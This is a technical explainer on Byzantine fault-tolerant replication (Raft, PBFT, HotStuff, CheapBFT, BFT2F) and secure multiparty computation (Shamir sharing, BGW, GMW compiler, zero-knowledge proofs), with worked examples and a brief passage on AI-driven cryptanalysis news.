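In Raft, the leader sends a request to n − 1 followers and receives n − 1 acknowledgements. It can announce the commitment in its next regular message, so the total is 2(n − 1) messages, not counting the client's. PBFT needs n − 1 messages to pre-prepare, (n − 1)² to prepare and n(n − 1) to commit, a total of 2n(n − 1), so doubling the number of replicas roughly quadruples its traffic.

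*HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) made the number of messages grow linearly with the number of replicas. Replicas send their signed votes only to the leader, which combines 2f + 1 of them into a threshold signature, a short signature that only a large enough group can produce together. The leader sends this signature to every replica as proof of the vote. HotStuff has three rounds of proposals and votes, followed by an announcement of the decision, for a total of 7(n − 1) messages.

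| Faults tolerated | Raft | PBFT | HotStuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 24 | 21 |
| 3 | 12 | 180 | 63 |
| 33 | 132 | 19,800 | 693 |

These are the messages for one decision, and all three protocols can order a large batch of requests in one decision.

HotStuff also needs less communication to change leaders. A new HotStuff leader has to show only the most recent proof of a vote, whereas a new PBFT primary forwards a whole quorum's messages. *Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022) notes that total communication still grows with the square of n if several leaders fail in a row.

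Sending fewer messages does not always make a protocol faster. With over 100 replicas, Yin and colleagues measured speeds for HotStuff comparable to those of BFT-SMaRt, an established Byzantine-tolerant library. HotStuff's extra round of votes ensures that a new leader learns of any earlier vote that could make honest replicas reject its proposal, but it also adds delay. *Fast-HotStuff* (Jalalzai, Niu and colleagues, 2020) went back to two rounds but made changing leaders somewhat less efficient. *HotStuff-1* (Kang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) kept the linear growth in messages and saved two message delays over the earlier HotStuff-2 by sending clients a provisional confirmation after a single phase.

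### Measured costs

Castro and Liskov's main optimisation was to avoid digital signatures in normal operation. They used message authentication codes instead, which are tags that two machines with a shared secret key can compute and check. On a computer of the time, a signature took 43 milliseconds and a code about 10 microseconds. A machine cannot use a code to prove to a third party who sent a message, so they had to adapt the protocol, and they kept signatures for changes of primary.

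They then built a file service on four replicas and ran a standard test that imitates a programmer copying, reading and compiling files. The test took 64.5 seconds, 3% longer than the 62.5 seconds on the ordinary, unreplicated file service in Digital Unix. This comparison understates the overhead of PBFT, because the ordinary service had to write some changes to disk before answering, while the replicated one relied on its four copies instead. The replicated service took 26% longer than an unreplicated version of their own program, which also didn't wait for the disk. A request that did nothing took 3.35 milliseconds with replication and 0.82 without. The tests had one client and no faults, and the software could not yet change its primary.

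In 2002, Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* reported that the replicated file service ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary file services. It was again faster than Digital Unix's service and slower than Linux's, which also did not wait for the disk. On a test that imitated the load of an internet provider, with less computing between requests, the replicated service handled 47% fewer transactions than the unreplicated version. Going from four replicas to seven slowed the programmer's test by only 3%.

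By then the software could change its primary, usually within a few milliseconds. But the experimenters triggered each change by telling all the replicas to switch at the same moment, so the measurement leaves out the wait for timers to expire, which can be the largest part of the delay. In *Breaking Fault Lines* (2026), a newer protocol running on 25 widely separated replicas stopped for roughly three seconds when its leader crashed, and the timeout accounted for two of them. That experiment didn't include a lying leader either.

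None of these file-service tests compares PBFT with crash-tolerant replication, the alternative most engineers would consider. *Pirateship* (Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) compares crash-tolerant and Byzantine-tolerant protocols on similar machines in one Microsoft cloud region. Its version of Raft adds occasional signatures. Autobahn is a recent Byzantine-tolerant protocol designed for speed. The figures marked "about" are calculated from ratios in the paper.

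| Protocol | Replicas | Faults tolerated | Transactions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Raft | 5 | 2 crashes | 520,000 |
| Signed Raft | 7 | 3 crashes | about 397,000 |
| Autobahn | 7 | 2 liars | about 389,000 |
| HotStuff | 7 | 2 liars | about 236,000 |

For the same number of faults, Autobahn reaches about three quarters of Raft's throughput, and HotStuff reaches less than half. When Raft also runs on seven machines, it is barely faster than Autobahn, which suggests that most of Autobahn's disadvantage comes from having to supply two more replicas. The comparison isn't exact, because Autobahn ran on its own code while the other protocols shared a codebase. It also covers only runs without faults.

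### Hardware that prevents contradictions

The attack on Raft works because the leader can send conflicting messages to two followers. If replicas couldn't do this, 2f + 1 of them would be enough even for Byzantine faults. Two quorums of f + 1 might still have only a faulty replica in common, but that replica would have had to send the same messages to both.

Kapitza, Behl and colleagues achieved this in *CheapBFT* (2012) with a small circuit board in each replica. The board holds a secret key and a counter that only goes up. It stamps each outgoing message with the next counter value and an authentication code, so no two messages get the same value. Suppose a lying leader has "pay Alice" stamped as message 7 and "pay Bob" as message 8, then sends one follower only message 8. The follower detects that message 7 is missing and does not act on message 8 until message 7 arrives.

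CheapBFT saves more by leaving f of its 2f + 1 replicas passive. The other f + 1 order and execute the requests and must all agree, while the passive ones only receive updates. If anything looks wrong, the system switches to a protocol that uses every replica. In a test near the worst case, the switch interrupted service for at most 254 milliseconds. In a test with empty requests, where both systems were set up to tolerate one fault, CheapBFT used 37% less processor time and 58% less network traffic than BFT-SMaRt, which needed four replicas. However, any authorised client can force the switch by reporting a problem.

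All this depends on the board's roughly 21,500 lines of code being correct and its key staying secret. All the boards share one key, so an attacker who extracts it from one board can forge the stamps of all the others.

Some companies now protect the whole program instead of just a counter. Microsoft's ledger service and Signal's service for recovering encryption keys run crash-tolerant protocols inside trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that are meant to keep even the machine's owner from altering the program. Mishra and colleagues point out that attackers have extracted secrets from every major type of trusted execution environment. Their protocol, Pirateship, commits requests as Raft does and uses a Byzantine-tolerant protocol to audit them shortly afterwards, without extra messages. When they made a leader send conflicting batches to two groups of replicas, both batches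 were committed at first. The audits then stalled, the replicas replaced the leader and undid one of the histories, and service returned to normal about ten seconds after the attack began. A client that can't risk such a reversal has to wait for the audit.

### When more than f replicas lie

PBFT's guarantees no longer hold once f + 1 replicas are Byzantine. In a simulation in *QUANTAS 2 An Abstract, Concrete and Byzantine Simulator* (2026), PBFT's throughput fell gradually from 166 committed values to 134 as the number of Byzantine replicas rose from zero to six. With more than seven, throughput rose sharply because the Byzantine replicas had defeated the protocol, so an operator monitoring only throughput would have mistaken the failure for an improvement.

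*Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (Li and Mazières, 2007) presents BFT2F, a variant of PBFT that limits the damage when more than f but at most 2f replicas are faulty. In the paper's example, four replicas decide whose card opens which door on a campus. With PBFT, an attacker who controls two of them can open any door without leaving a record. In BFT2F, each client's request includes a hash of the history it has seen, and honest replicas refuse a request whose history conflicts with their own. Every quorum of 2f + 1 still has an honest member, so the faulty replicas cannot invent requests. They can still stop the service or split it into groups with different histories. On the campus, a cancelled card might keep working at some doors until somebody notices.

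Whether this is good enough depends on the service. A bank customer with $1,000 could withdraw the full amount from each of two groups. On a railway, two groups that each controlled half of the signals could cause a collision. BFT2F also relies on slow signatures. A file-service test took 17.5 seconds with BFT2F, 13.7 with PBFT and 8.3 without replication.

A designer can also ask for protection from wrong answers without requiring the service to keep running. Mishra and colleagues derive the number of replicas from three limits. The service must keep running despite up to c crashes and l liars, and up to s liars must not be able to make it give contradictory results. The service needs at least 2(c + l) + s + 1 replicas. Setting c = f and the others to zero gives Raft's 2f + 1, while l = s = f with no separate crashes gives PBFT's 3f + 1. Two replicas are enough to prevent one liar from causing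 a contradiction if either may halt the service by refusing to agree, but keeping the service running despite the liar requires four.

### Who uses which

Byzantine tolerance is used mainly in blockchains, shared records whose replicas belong to different companies or to strangers who might profit from lying. *Flow* (2020) describes a blockchain that uses HotStuff and applies the one-third limit to the money participants have staked, so nobody can gain influence just by adding machines. *A Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus Library for Hyperledger Fabric* (2021) reports that its library for Fabric, a blockchain system for businesses, processed about 2,500 transactions per second with seven replicas on a local network and about 1,000 over long distances. The library was slower than the mature Raft software that Fabric could already use.

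Inside data centres, Raft and Paxos are still the usual choice. *Recipe* (2025) says this is because Byzantine protocols are slower and more complex and need more replicas. Another reason, according to *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023), is that cloud customers mostly don't run their own replicas, so it makes little sense to assume that two thirds of the participants are honest. If one company runs every replica with the same software and administrators, an attacker who can take over one can probably take over the rest. Castro and Liskov themselves see little benefit in replication when failures are strongly correlated.

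Data centres can also protect against accidental errors with less overhead than Byzantine tolerance. Roth and Haeberlen, in *Do Not Overpay for Fault Tolerance!*, suggest running a calculation several times and shutting the machine down if the results differ. Random memory errors are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer twice, so this turns nearly all of them into crashes, which Raft can handle. It doesn't protect against an intruder, who can give the same false answer every time. For intruders, *CFT-Forensics* (2023) proposes adding records to crash-tolerant protocols so that an auditor can later identify a replica that sent false information. This also adds less overhead than Byzantine tolerance, but the false information may cause harm before the auditor finds it.

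## Computing on secret shares against an adversary with unlimited computing power

A Byzantine PBFT replica can leak all the data, because each replica holds a full copy. With secret sharing, each machine stores only shares of the data, and the machines compute on those shares without reconstructing the data. In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson proved that n parties can compute any function this way, and Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård published a parallel result the same year.

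Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson's protocol, known as BGW, tolerates t semi-honest parties out of n if n is at least 2t + 1, and t malicious ones if n is at least 3t + 1. Both limits follow from simple facts about polynomials. The adversary may have unlimited computing power, but each pair of parties needs a private channel. The three inventors never published a full proof, but *Foundations of Secure Computation* (Asharov, 2014) gives one.

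### Sharing a secret as points on a line

BGW uses a scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime larger than n. If the prime is 11, for example, 14 counts as 3. To share the secret 5 among four parties, a dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and privately sends party x the value of 5 + 3x. The four shares are 8, 0, 3 and 6. The secret is the line's value at 0, which nobody receives.

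Any two parties can find the line and therefore the secret. From party 1 to party 2 the value drops by 8, which is the same as rising by 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3 and the secret is 8 − 3 = 5. One party alone learns nothing about the secret, however fast its computer. Party 1's share of 8 fits every possible secret with exactly one slope, such as a secret of 5 with slope 3 or a secret of 0 with slope 8, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope.

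The dealer hides a secret from any t parties who pool their shares by using a random polynomial of degree t, such as a parabola for t = 2. Any t + 1 shares determine the polynomial, but t shares are equally consistent with every possible secret.

### Correcting a false share

Malicious parties can report false shares when the group tries to recover a secret. Suppose party 3 reports 7 instead of 3, so the four reports are 8, 0, 7 and 6. The true line still passes through three of them. Any other line crosses the true line at most once, so it can match at most one honest report and the false one. If at most one party is lying, the others can recover the secret by finding the line that passes through three reports, and they can identify party 3 as the liar because its report is not on that line.

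With only the first three parties, the reports are 8, 0 and 7. These points aren't on one line, so somebody has lied. Parties 1 and 2's reports give the secret 5, parties 1 and 3's give 3, and parties 2 and 3's give 8. Each answer fits two of the reports, so nobody can tell which is right. With only two parties, nobody would notice a lie, because a line can be drawn through any two points.

The same count works for any t. The true polynomial matches at least n − t reports. A wrong polynomial of degree t agrees with the true one at at most t points, so it matches at most t honest reports and t false ones. The true polynomial is therefore sure to have the most matches if n − t is greater than 2t, that is, if n is at least 3t + 1. Detecting a false report without correcting it takes only 2t + 1 parties.

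Engineers call this set of shares a Reed-Solomon code. Asharov notes that an efficient algorithm can correct up to (n − t − 1)/2 errors in it. This limit equals t when n = 3t + 1, so the parties can correct t errors without trying every possible polynomial.

### Adding and multiplying shares

The parties first write the function as a series of additions and multiplications. Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen (2009) explain in *Multiparty Computation, an Introduction* that any computation can take this form. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "a and b" is a × b, and "not a" is 1 − a. Each party secret-shares its input, the parties carry out the operations on the shares, and everyone sends their shares of the result to whoever should learn it.

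As with sharing by sum, the parties can add without sending messages, because the sum of two lines is a line. Multiplication is harder, because multiplying two lines gives a parabola. In general, multiplying two polynomials of degree t gives one of degree 2t, which takes 2t + 1 points to determine, so BGW needs at least 2t + 1 parties even if all of them are semi-honest.

The parties must also reduce the degree back to t, or the next multiplication would double it again. Each party therefore shares its product using a new random line. A parabola's value at 0 is three times its value at 1, minus three times its value at 2, plus its value at 3. In the three-party case, each party applies this formula to the new shares it has received. The table shows how three parties multiply 5 by 2.

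| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 5, from 5 + 3x | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Shares of 2, from 2 + 4x | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Product of the party's two shares | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Party 1 shares its 4, using 4 + 2x | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Party 2 shares its 0, using 5x | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Party 3 shares its 9, using 9 + x | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| New shares, from the formula | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The new shares lie on the line 10 + 3x, so they are a proper sharing of 10, and no party has seen another's product.

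Each multiplication takes n(n − 1) messages, though later protocols need less communication. According to *On the (Quantum) Communication Complexity of Secure MPC from a Random Oracle* (Hoover, Persiano and Yeo, 2026), the best protocols without computational assumptions send an amount of data proportional to the number of operations times t/(n − 2t), and for some functions no such protocol can do better. By this formula, a group of 101 parties must send about a hundred times as much data to tolerate 50 semi-honest parties as to tolerate 25.

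### A dealer who hands out inconsistent shares

Error correction works only if the dealer put all the shares on one polynomial. Suppose party 4 is a malicious dealer and gives the first three parties the shares 8, 0 and 1, which are not on a line. When the group opens the secret, party 4 can report its own share as 6, 3 or 2. Each choice puts three of the four points on a line, so the group recovers 5, 6 or 9 respectively as the secret. If the secret is a bid in an auction, the dealer can choose among three bids after seeing everyone else's.

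Verifiable secret sharing prevents this. In BGW's version, the dealer fills in a grid in which every row and every column follows a polynomial of degree t. The ordinary shares are in column 0. The grid below comes from the formula 5 + 3y + x + 3xy, where y is the row and x is the column.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
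| Row 2 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Row 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

Party 2 privately receives row 2 and column 2, and party 3 receives row 3 and column 3. Both therefore receive the cells at row 2, column 3 (which contains 10) and row 3, column 2 (which contains 1), and they check that their values match. Every pair of parties does this check. Asharov proves that if the rows and columns of at least t + 1 parties all agree, only one grid fits them, so the dealer can no longer change the secret. Any t parties still learn nothing about the secret from the extra numbers.

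If two parties disagree, they publicly announce the values they hold, and the dealer must publish the row and column of anyone whose values are wrong. An honest dealer reveals only the rows and columns of parties that lied, which the adversary already has. The sharing is accepted if at least n − t parties are satisfied with everything the dealer has published. Since n − t is at least 2t + 1, at least t + 1 of the satisfied parties are honest, which is enough to determine the grid.

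Multiplication needs a further check, because a malicious party can share the wrong product. The products are on a polynomial of degree 2t, and correcting t errors would take 4t + 1 parties. BGW needs only 3t + 1 because each party shares its product in a way that lets the others verify it. The group excludes anyone who fails, and the honest parties alone have the 2t + 1 points needed to determine the polynomial. Asharov also found a way to skip one of the most resource-intensive steps of this check.

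### Tolerating more liars by accepting a tiny error

In 1989 Rabin and Ben-Or raised the limit for malicious parties from a third to a half. Their protocol has a tiny chance of failing, and it needs a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message from a sender.

Their method identifies false shares directly, so the honest parties don't have to outnumber the liars two to one. The dealer attaches a tag to each share and gives the other parties secret keys for checking the tag. In the three-party example with reports of 8, 0 and 7, party 3's tag would not match the 7. The other two parties would discard the 7 and recover 5 from their own shares. Since n is at least 2t + 1, at least t + 1 honest shares remain.

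A dishonest party has to guess a key to pass off a false share. Computing power doesn't help, because the dishonest party has no information about the key, and with 2⁴⁰ possible keys, a guess succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. The parties also test a random selection of the keys and tags at the start, since a malicious dealer could otherwise issue tags that make honest parties appear to be lying.

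Three parties can't create a broadcast channel themselves if one of them may lie, for the same reason that three Byzantine generals can't agree. Signatures solve the generals' problem, but an adversary with unlimited computing power can forge ordinary signatures.

### Perfect, statistical and computational security

Cryptographers call an adversary unbounded if it can carry out any computation, however long, and bounded if it is limited to computations that are feasible in practice. They distinguish three levels of security:

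- With perfect security, even an unbounded adversary gains exactly nothing over the ideal model, and cheating never succeeds.
- With statistical security, an unbounded adversary succeeds only with a tiny probability, the statistical error.
- With computational security, an unbounded adversary could break the protocol, but a bounded one cannot as long as some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, is as hard as it seems.

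The parties can check a dealer's shares at either of the first two levels. BGW's grid gives perfect security. Cramer and colleagues describe a statistical test in which the dealer shares both the secret s and a random number r. The parties then choose a random number e and open only e × s + r. The random r hides the secret. If the shares of s are inconsistent, the combination looks consistent for at most one value of e. A cheating dealer therefore escapes detection at most one time in 11 in the small example, and about once in a trillion with a 40-bit prime.

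The next table, adapted from Cramer and colleagues, shows how many of the parties the adversary may control.

| Adversary | Perfect security | Statistical security | Computational security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | fewer than half | fewer than half | all but one |
| Malicious, if the parties have a broadcast channel | fewer than a third | fewer than half | fewer than half |
| Malicious, if they have none | fewer than a third | fewer than a third | fewer than half |

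Broadcast alone doesn't raise the limit for perfect security, so Rabin and Ben-Or also had to allow the small error. The computational entry without broadcast relies on signatures. The limits in the malicious rows apply when the honest parties must always get their results. If security with abort is enough, computational protocols can tolerate up to n − 1 malicious parties.

A limit on the number of cheaters can be too crude if some parties are more likely to collude than others. Hirt and Maurer replaced the limit t with a list of the groups that might cheat together. They showed that perfect security against malicious parties is possible exactly when no three groups on the list together include everybody. Suppose 40 parties belong to two rival camps of 20, and the cheaters are either up to 18 members of one camp or at most three parties drawn from both. Any three such groups together include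 at most 39 parties, 18 from each camp and three more, so a protocol exists. Ordinary BGW tolerates at most 13 cheaters among 40 parties.

### Why two parties need computational assumptions

Suppose two companies want to find out whether both are willing to merge. Each has a bit, which is 1 if it is willing, and the result is 1 only if both bits are 1. An unwilling company should not learn whether the other was willing. Cramer and colleagues prove that no protocol can do this perfectly against an unbounded adversary, even if both companies are semi-honest.

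The proof considers the complete record of messages between the two companies, in two cases where the first company is unwilling.

1. The second company is also unwilling. It must not learn the first company's bit, so a willing first company must have been able to produce the same record.
2. The second company is willing. A willing first company must not have been able to produce this record, because two willing companies could then end up with the wrong result.

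The first company can therefore discover the second company's bit. It tries every random choice it could have made had it been willing, and checks whether any would have produced the record it has. If one would, the second company was unwilling; otherwise it was willing.

The argument also extends to protocols with small errors and to larger groups. If n parties could tolerate n/2 semi-honest parties, two companies could each play half of them and solve the merger problem. The limit of n/2 therefore applies to every protocol with perfect or statistical security, though some functions escape it. Two parties can compute the XOR of their bits by exchanging them, just as two companies can swap bids to find the total. Of the 16 functions of two bits, eight can be computed with such security and eight, including AND and OR, cannot.

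The first company's search would take far too long on a real computer, so computational assumptions help. Cramer and colleagues sketch a protocol that uses public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. A willing first company creates a normal pair of keys. An unwilling one creates a public key by a different method that produces no private key. The second company can't tell which kind of public key it has received. It encrypts its bit with the key and sends back the ciphertext. The first company decrypts the bit and announces it if it can, and otherwise announces 0.

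This protects the first company's bit perfectly, but the second company's bit is only as safe as the encryption. It also works only if both companies are semi-honest, because a malicious one could create a private key, read the other's bit and still announce 0.

Other ways around the impossibility include a noisy channel and a limit on how much the parties can store. Hoover and colleagues note that parties who can send each other quantum states need only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, whereas parties on an ordinary network need public-key cryptography.

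### Messages recorded now and decrypted later

BGW also assumes private channels. On the internet, parties usually create these with encryption, so a real deployment has only computational security against someone who taps the network. An eavesdropper who records all the encrypted shares and breaks the encryption years later can reconstruct every input without corrupting any party. Refreshing the shares periodically doesn't help, because the recorded shares are still enough to reconstruct the inputs. The parties could avoid this by meeting in person to exchange random keys as long as their messages, but this is rarely practical.

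Later advances threaten secrecy more than correctness. An attacker who wants to change an auction's result by forging a signature has to do it while the auction is running, but two hospitals that pool their patient records need encryption that will stay secure for decades. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the US National Security Agency's advisory of 2 December 2026, which warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

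AI has made this risk more urgent. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and have not disclosed their methods or named the affected systems. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had been briefed, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Many secure computation protocols use RSA or elliptic curves for their private channels, commitments or oblivious transfers.

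The recommended replacements are post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and, according to Anthropic, aren't affected by the new weaknesses. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found a new quantum attack on two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and three companion papers support the security of this type of encryption.

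Two earlier results had little effect on systems in use. In July, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found a way to recover keys in under four hours from a small test version of HAWK, a signature scheme still a candidate for standardisation. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported progress against old 1,024-bit RSA keys, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

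None of these discoveries changes BGW's thresholds, which don't depend on any problem being hard, though they matter for the encrypted channels that carry the shares. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, but this can't protect messages an eavesdropper has already recorded.

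## The Goldreich-Micali-Wigderson compiler: proving that each message was honest

The two companies that want to know whether both are willing to merge need a protocol that relies on the adversary's limited computing power. In 1987 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *How to Play Any Mental Game*, gave such a protocol, which protects each semi-honest party even if all the others pool what they see. They also gave a general method, called the GMW compiler, for turning a protocol that is secure against semi-honest parties into one that withstands malicious parties.

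### The semi-honest protocol

The original version encodes each bit as a permutation of five objects. Textbooks use a simpler version with XOR shares. Each company splits its bit into two random bits whose XOR is that bit, keeps one and sends the other to its rival. Each company also holds one XOR share of every intermediate value.

The companies write the function as a series of XOR, NOT and AND operations, called gates. For an XOR gate, each company takes the XOR of its own two shares. For a NOT gate, one company flips its share. Neither gate requires messages, but an AND gate does, because its result depends on combinations of shares that different companies hold.

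Suppose both companies are willing to merge, so both bits are 1. The first company splits its 1 into a 0, which it keeps, and a 1, which it sends. The second company happens to do the same. The first company picks a random bit, say 1, as its own share of the result. It doesn't know which shares the second company holds, so it works out what the second company's share of the result should be in each of the four possible cases.

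| Second company's shares of the first bit and the second bit | First bit | Second bit | First AND second | Second company's share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second company holds 1 and 0, so it needs the entry in the third row. It fetches this entry by oblivious transfer, so the first company doesn't learn which row it chose. The transfer here has four messages instead of two. The entry is 0, but the second company learns nothing from it alone, because the first company's random bit masks every entry in the last column. The two companies then exchange their shares of the result, 1 and 0. The XOR of the shares is 1, so they both learn that both are willing.

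A malicious second company can send 1 instead of 0. The first company then computes 1 XOR 1, gets 0 and concludes that there will be no merger, while the second company knows the true answer. The first company can't detect the lie, because any two bits are a valid XOR sharing of some bit. With Shamir's scheme and enough parties, a false share can be detected because it doesn't fit on the line with the others. In a longer XOR-shared computation, a party can also flip its share of an intermediate value, which flips that value for the rest of the run.

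### Cheating in an oblivious transfer

Goldreich and colleagues built oblivious transfer from a trapdoor permutation, a function that shuffles a set of numbers and that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. A toy example is to cube a number and keep the remainder after division by 33. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out that raising the result to the seventh power, and again keeping the remainder, recovers the original number. Real systems replace 33 with a number hundreds of digits long, which nobody is known to be able to factor on an ordinary computer.

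Suppose the sender has two one-bit messages, both of which happen to be 1, and the receiver wants the first.

1. The receiver picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7. It cubes the 5, which gives 26, leaves the 7 alone, and sends 26 and 7.
2. The sender reverses the cubing on both numbers and gets 5 and 28. It can't tell which of the two the receiver had cubed, because the cube of a random number is just as random.
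3. The sender masks each message with a bit that is 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one. Since 5 is odd and 28 is even, it sends 1 XOR 1, which is 0, and 1 XOR 0, which is 1.
4. The receiver knows that the first mask came from 5, so it removes the mask and reads the first message. To read the second, it would have to know whether the cube root of 7 is odd, which is infeasible to work out when the numbers are large.

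A malicious receiver cubes both numbers and sends 26 and 13. It then knows both cube roots and can read both messages, while the sender still sees two random-looking numbers. Goldreich and colleagues point out this attack. In the merger example, a second company that read all four table entries would find one that differs from the others. That entry's position would reveal the first company's share, and with it the first company's bit.

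### The three steps of the compiler

The compiler makes each party prove that every message it sends is the one the protocol prescribes. The party uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so its input and random numbers stay secret. *Malicious Security and the GMW Compiler* (Heath, 2025) describes the compiled protocol as the semi-honest one with such a proof after every message. If a proof fails, the recipient aborts. The parties have to take two other steps before the first message.

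**Committing to inputs.** Each party publishes a commitment to its input. Without this commitment, a proof would show only that some input explains the latest message, so a company could send one message as a willing partner and the next as an unwilling one.

**Tossing coins jointly.** A party that picks its own random numbers can cheat while sending only messages that the protocol allows. The malicious receiver could claim that it picked 13 at random as the second number. An honest receiver might have picked 13 too, so a proof that the message follows from the receiver's random numbers would succeed.

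The other party therefore has to help choose the random bits. The receiver commits to a random string, say 0110, and the sender replies with another, say 1100. The receiver must use the XOR of the two, 1010, wherever the protocol calls for random bits. It never opens the commitment, so the sender doesn't learn the result, but the sender knows the result is random because its own string was. Because the receiver has to use the number these bits produce, it doesn't know that number's cube root.

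**Proving each message.** Write Com(v; s) for a commitment to the value v made with the random number s. A party has published a commitment c to its input and a commitment d to its random string, and the other party has replied with the string r″. The protocol prescribes the k-th message mₖ through a public rule fₖ. With that message, the sender proves this statement:

There exist x, r′, s and s′ such that c = Com(x; s), d = Com(r′; s′) and mₖ = fₖ(x, r′ ⊕ r″, m₁, …, mₖ₋₁).

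Here ⊕ stands for XOR. The recipient knows c, d, r″, the rule and all the messages so far, while x, r′, s and s′ remain secret. In the merger example, the rule gives 0 as the second company's share of the result. If it sends 1, the statement is false, and the company can't produce a convincing proof.

### Proving that a graph has a three-colouring

In a zero-knowledge proof, an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement, a dishonest prover almost never convinces the verifier of a false one, and even a dishonest verifier learns nothing beyond the fact that the statement is true. The compiler needs such proofs for statements about any protocol. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson constructed them using a graph-colouring problem in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991, after a conference version in 1986).

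A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines called edges. It has a three-colouring if one can colour every point red, green or blue so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Finding a three-colouring of a large graph can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. A prover who knows a colouring can convince a verifier that it exists without showing it:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, for example by turning red into blue, blue into green and green into red. It then puts the new colour of each point in a separate locked box and hands over all the boxes.
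2. The verifier picks an edge at random.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the boxes at the two ends of that edge.
4. The verifier opens them and checks that they contain two different colours.

They repeat this many times, with a new shuffle each time. On a computer, commitments take the place of the boxes.

If the graph has no three-colouring, at least one edge must have a fault, however the prover fills the boxes. With m edges, the verifier picks a faulty one with probability at least 1/m, so the prover survives k rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. For example, four points that are all joined to one another have six edges and no three-colouring, so a cheating prover survives each round with probability at most 5/6, and 153 rounds with probability below 2⁻⁴⁰. Reaching 2⁻⁴⁰ takes about 28 rounds per edge, or 28,000 rounds for a graph with 1,000 edges. Goldreich and colleagues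 used m² rounds, which reduces the prover's chance of surviving to at most about e⁻ᵐ.

The verifier learns nothing because in each round it sees only two different colours in random order, and it could produce the same record without the prover. A simulator guesses which edge the verifier will pick, puts two different random colours in the boxes at that edge's ends and fills the other boxes with anything. If the verifier picks another edge, the simulator starts the round again. It needs about m attempts per round, which is feasible. The colours must be reshuffled each round, because a verifier who saw the same colours every time could piece together the whole colouring edge by edge.

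Three-colouring is also NP-complete, so one can translate any statement that is easy to check with the right secret information into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the statement is true. Anyone who knows the secret information can translate it into a colouring. The compiler's statement qualifies, because someone who knew x, r′, s and s′ could check it by recomputing the commitments and the message. Computer scientists had mostly used NP-completeness to argue that problems were hard to solve, and Goldreich and colleagues remarked that using it to build something was new.

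### What the compiled protocol guarantees

At each step, a malicious party can either send the prescribed message or fail the proof. If it keeps sending the prescribed messages, it is in the same position as a semi-honest party that chose its input before the run began, and the original protocol already protects the others from such a party. The compiler's additions don't leak anything, since the commitments hide their contents and a simulator can fake the proofs.

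The simulator must also extract the cheater's input from the cheater's proofs. In the colouring proof, for example, it can let the cheater fill the boxes once, ask about one edge, return the cheater's program to the moment before the question and ask about another. Repeating this for every edge reveals every colour, and the simulator can work out the secret input from the colouring. A real verifier can't do this, because it gets only one question for each set of boxes.

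The compiled protocol still allows false inputs and early exits, which no protocol can prevent, as Lindell points out in *Parallel Coin-Tossing and Constant-Round Secure Two-Party Computation* (2003). An unwilling company can commit to the input 1, learn whether its rival is willing, and then decline to sign anything. Every proof succeeds because all the company's messages follow the protocol for that input.

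When a majority of the parties are honest, the 1987 compiler prevents any party from gaining by stopping early. Before the computation starts, each party splits its input and random bits into shares and distributes them among the others, so that any majority, but no smaller group, can reconstruct them. If a party later stops responding, the others reconstruct its input and random bits and compute its remaining messages. A party can still drop out during this preparation, but it has no information about the result yet. Two parties can't use this method, because one party alone is not a majority. The drawback in a larger group is that any majority can reconstruct anyone's input at any time.

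### The cost of proofs about code

Goldreich and colleagues designed the generic compiler to show that secure protocols exist for every function, and it is far too slow to use. The statement to be proved contains the rule fₖ, which in an oblivious transfer includes cubing a number with hundreds of digits. The prover has to break the calculations for both the rule and the commitments into single operations on bits, then turn the whole thing into a graph. Suppose the graph for one message has a million edges and half a million points. At 28 rounds per edge, with a commitment to every point in every round, the prover would make about 14 trillion commitments to send that message.

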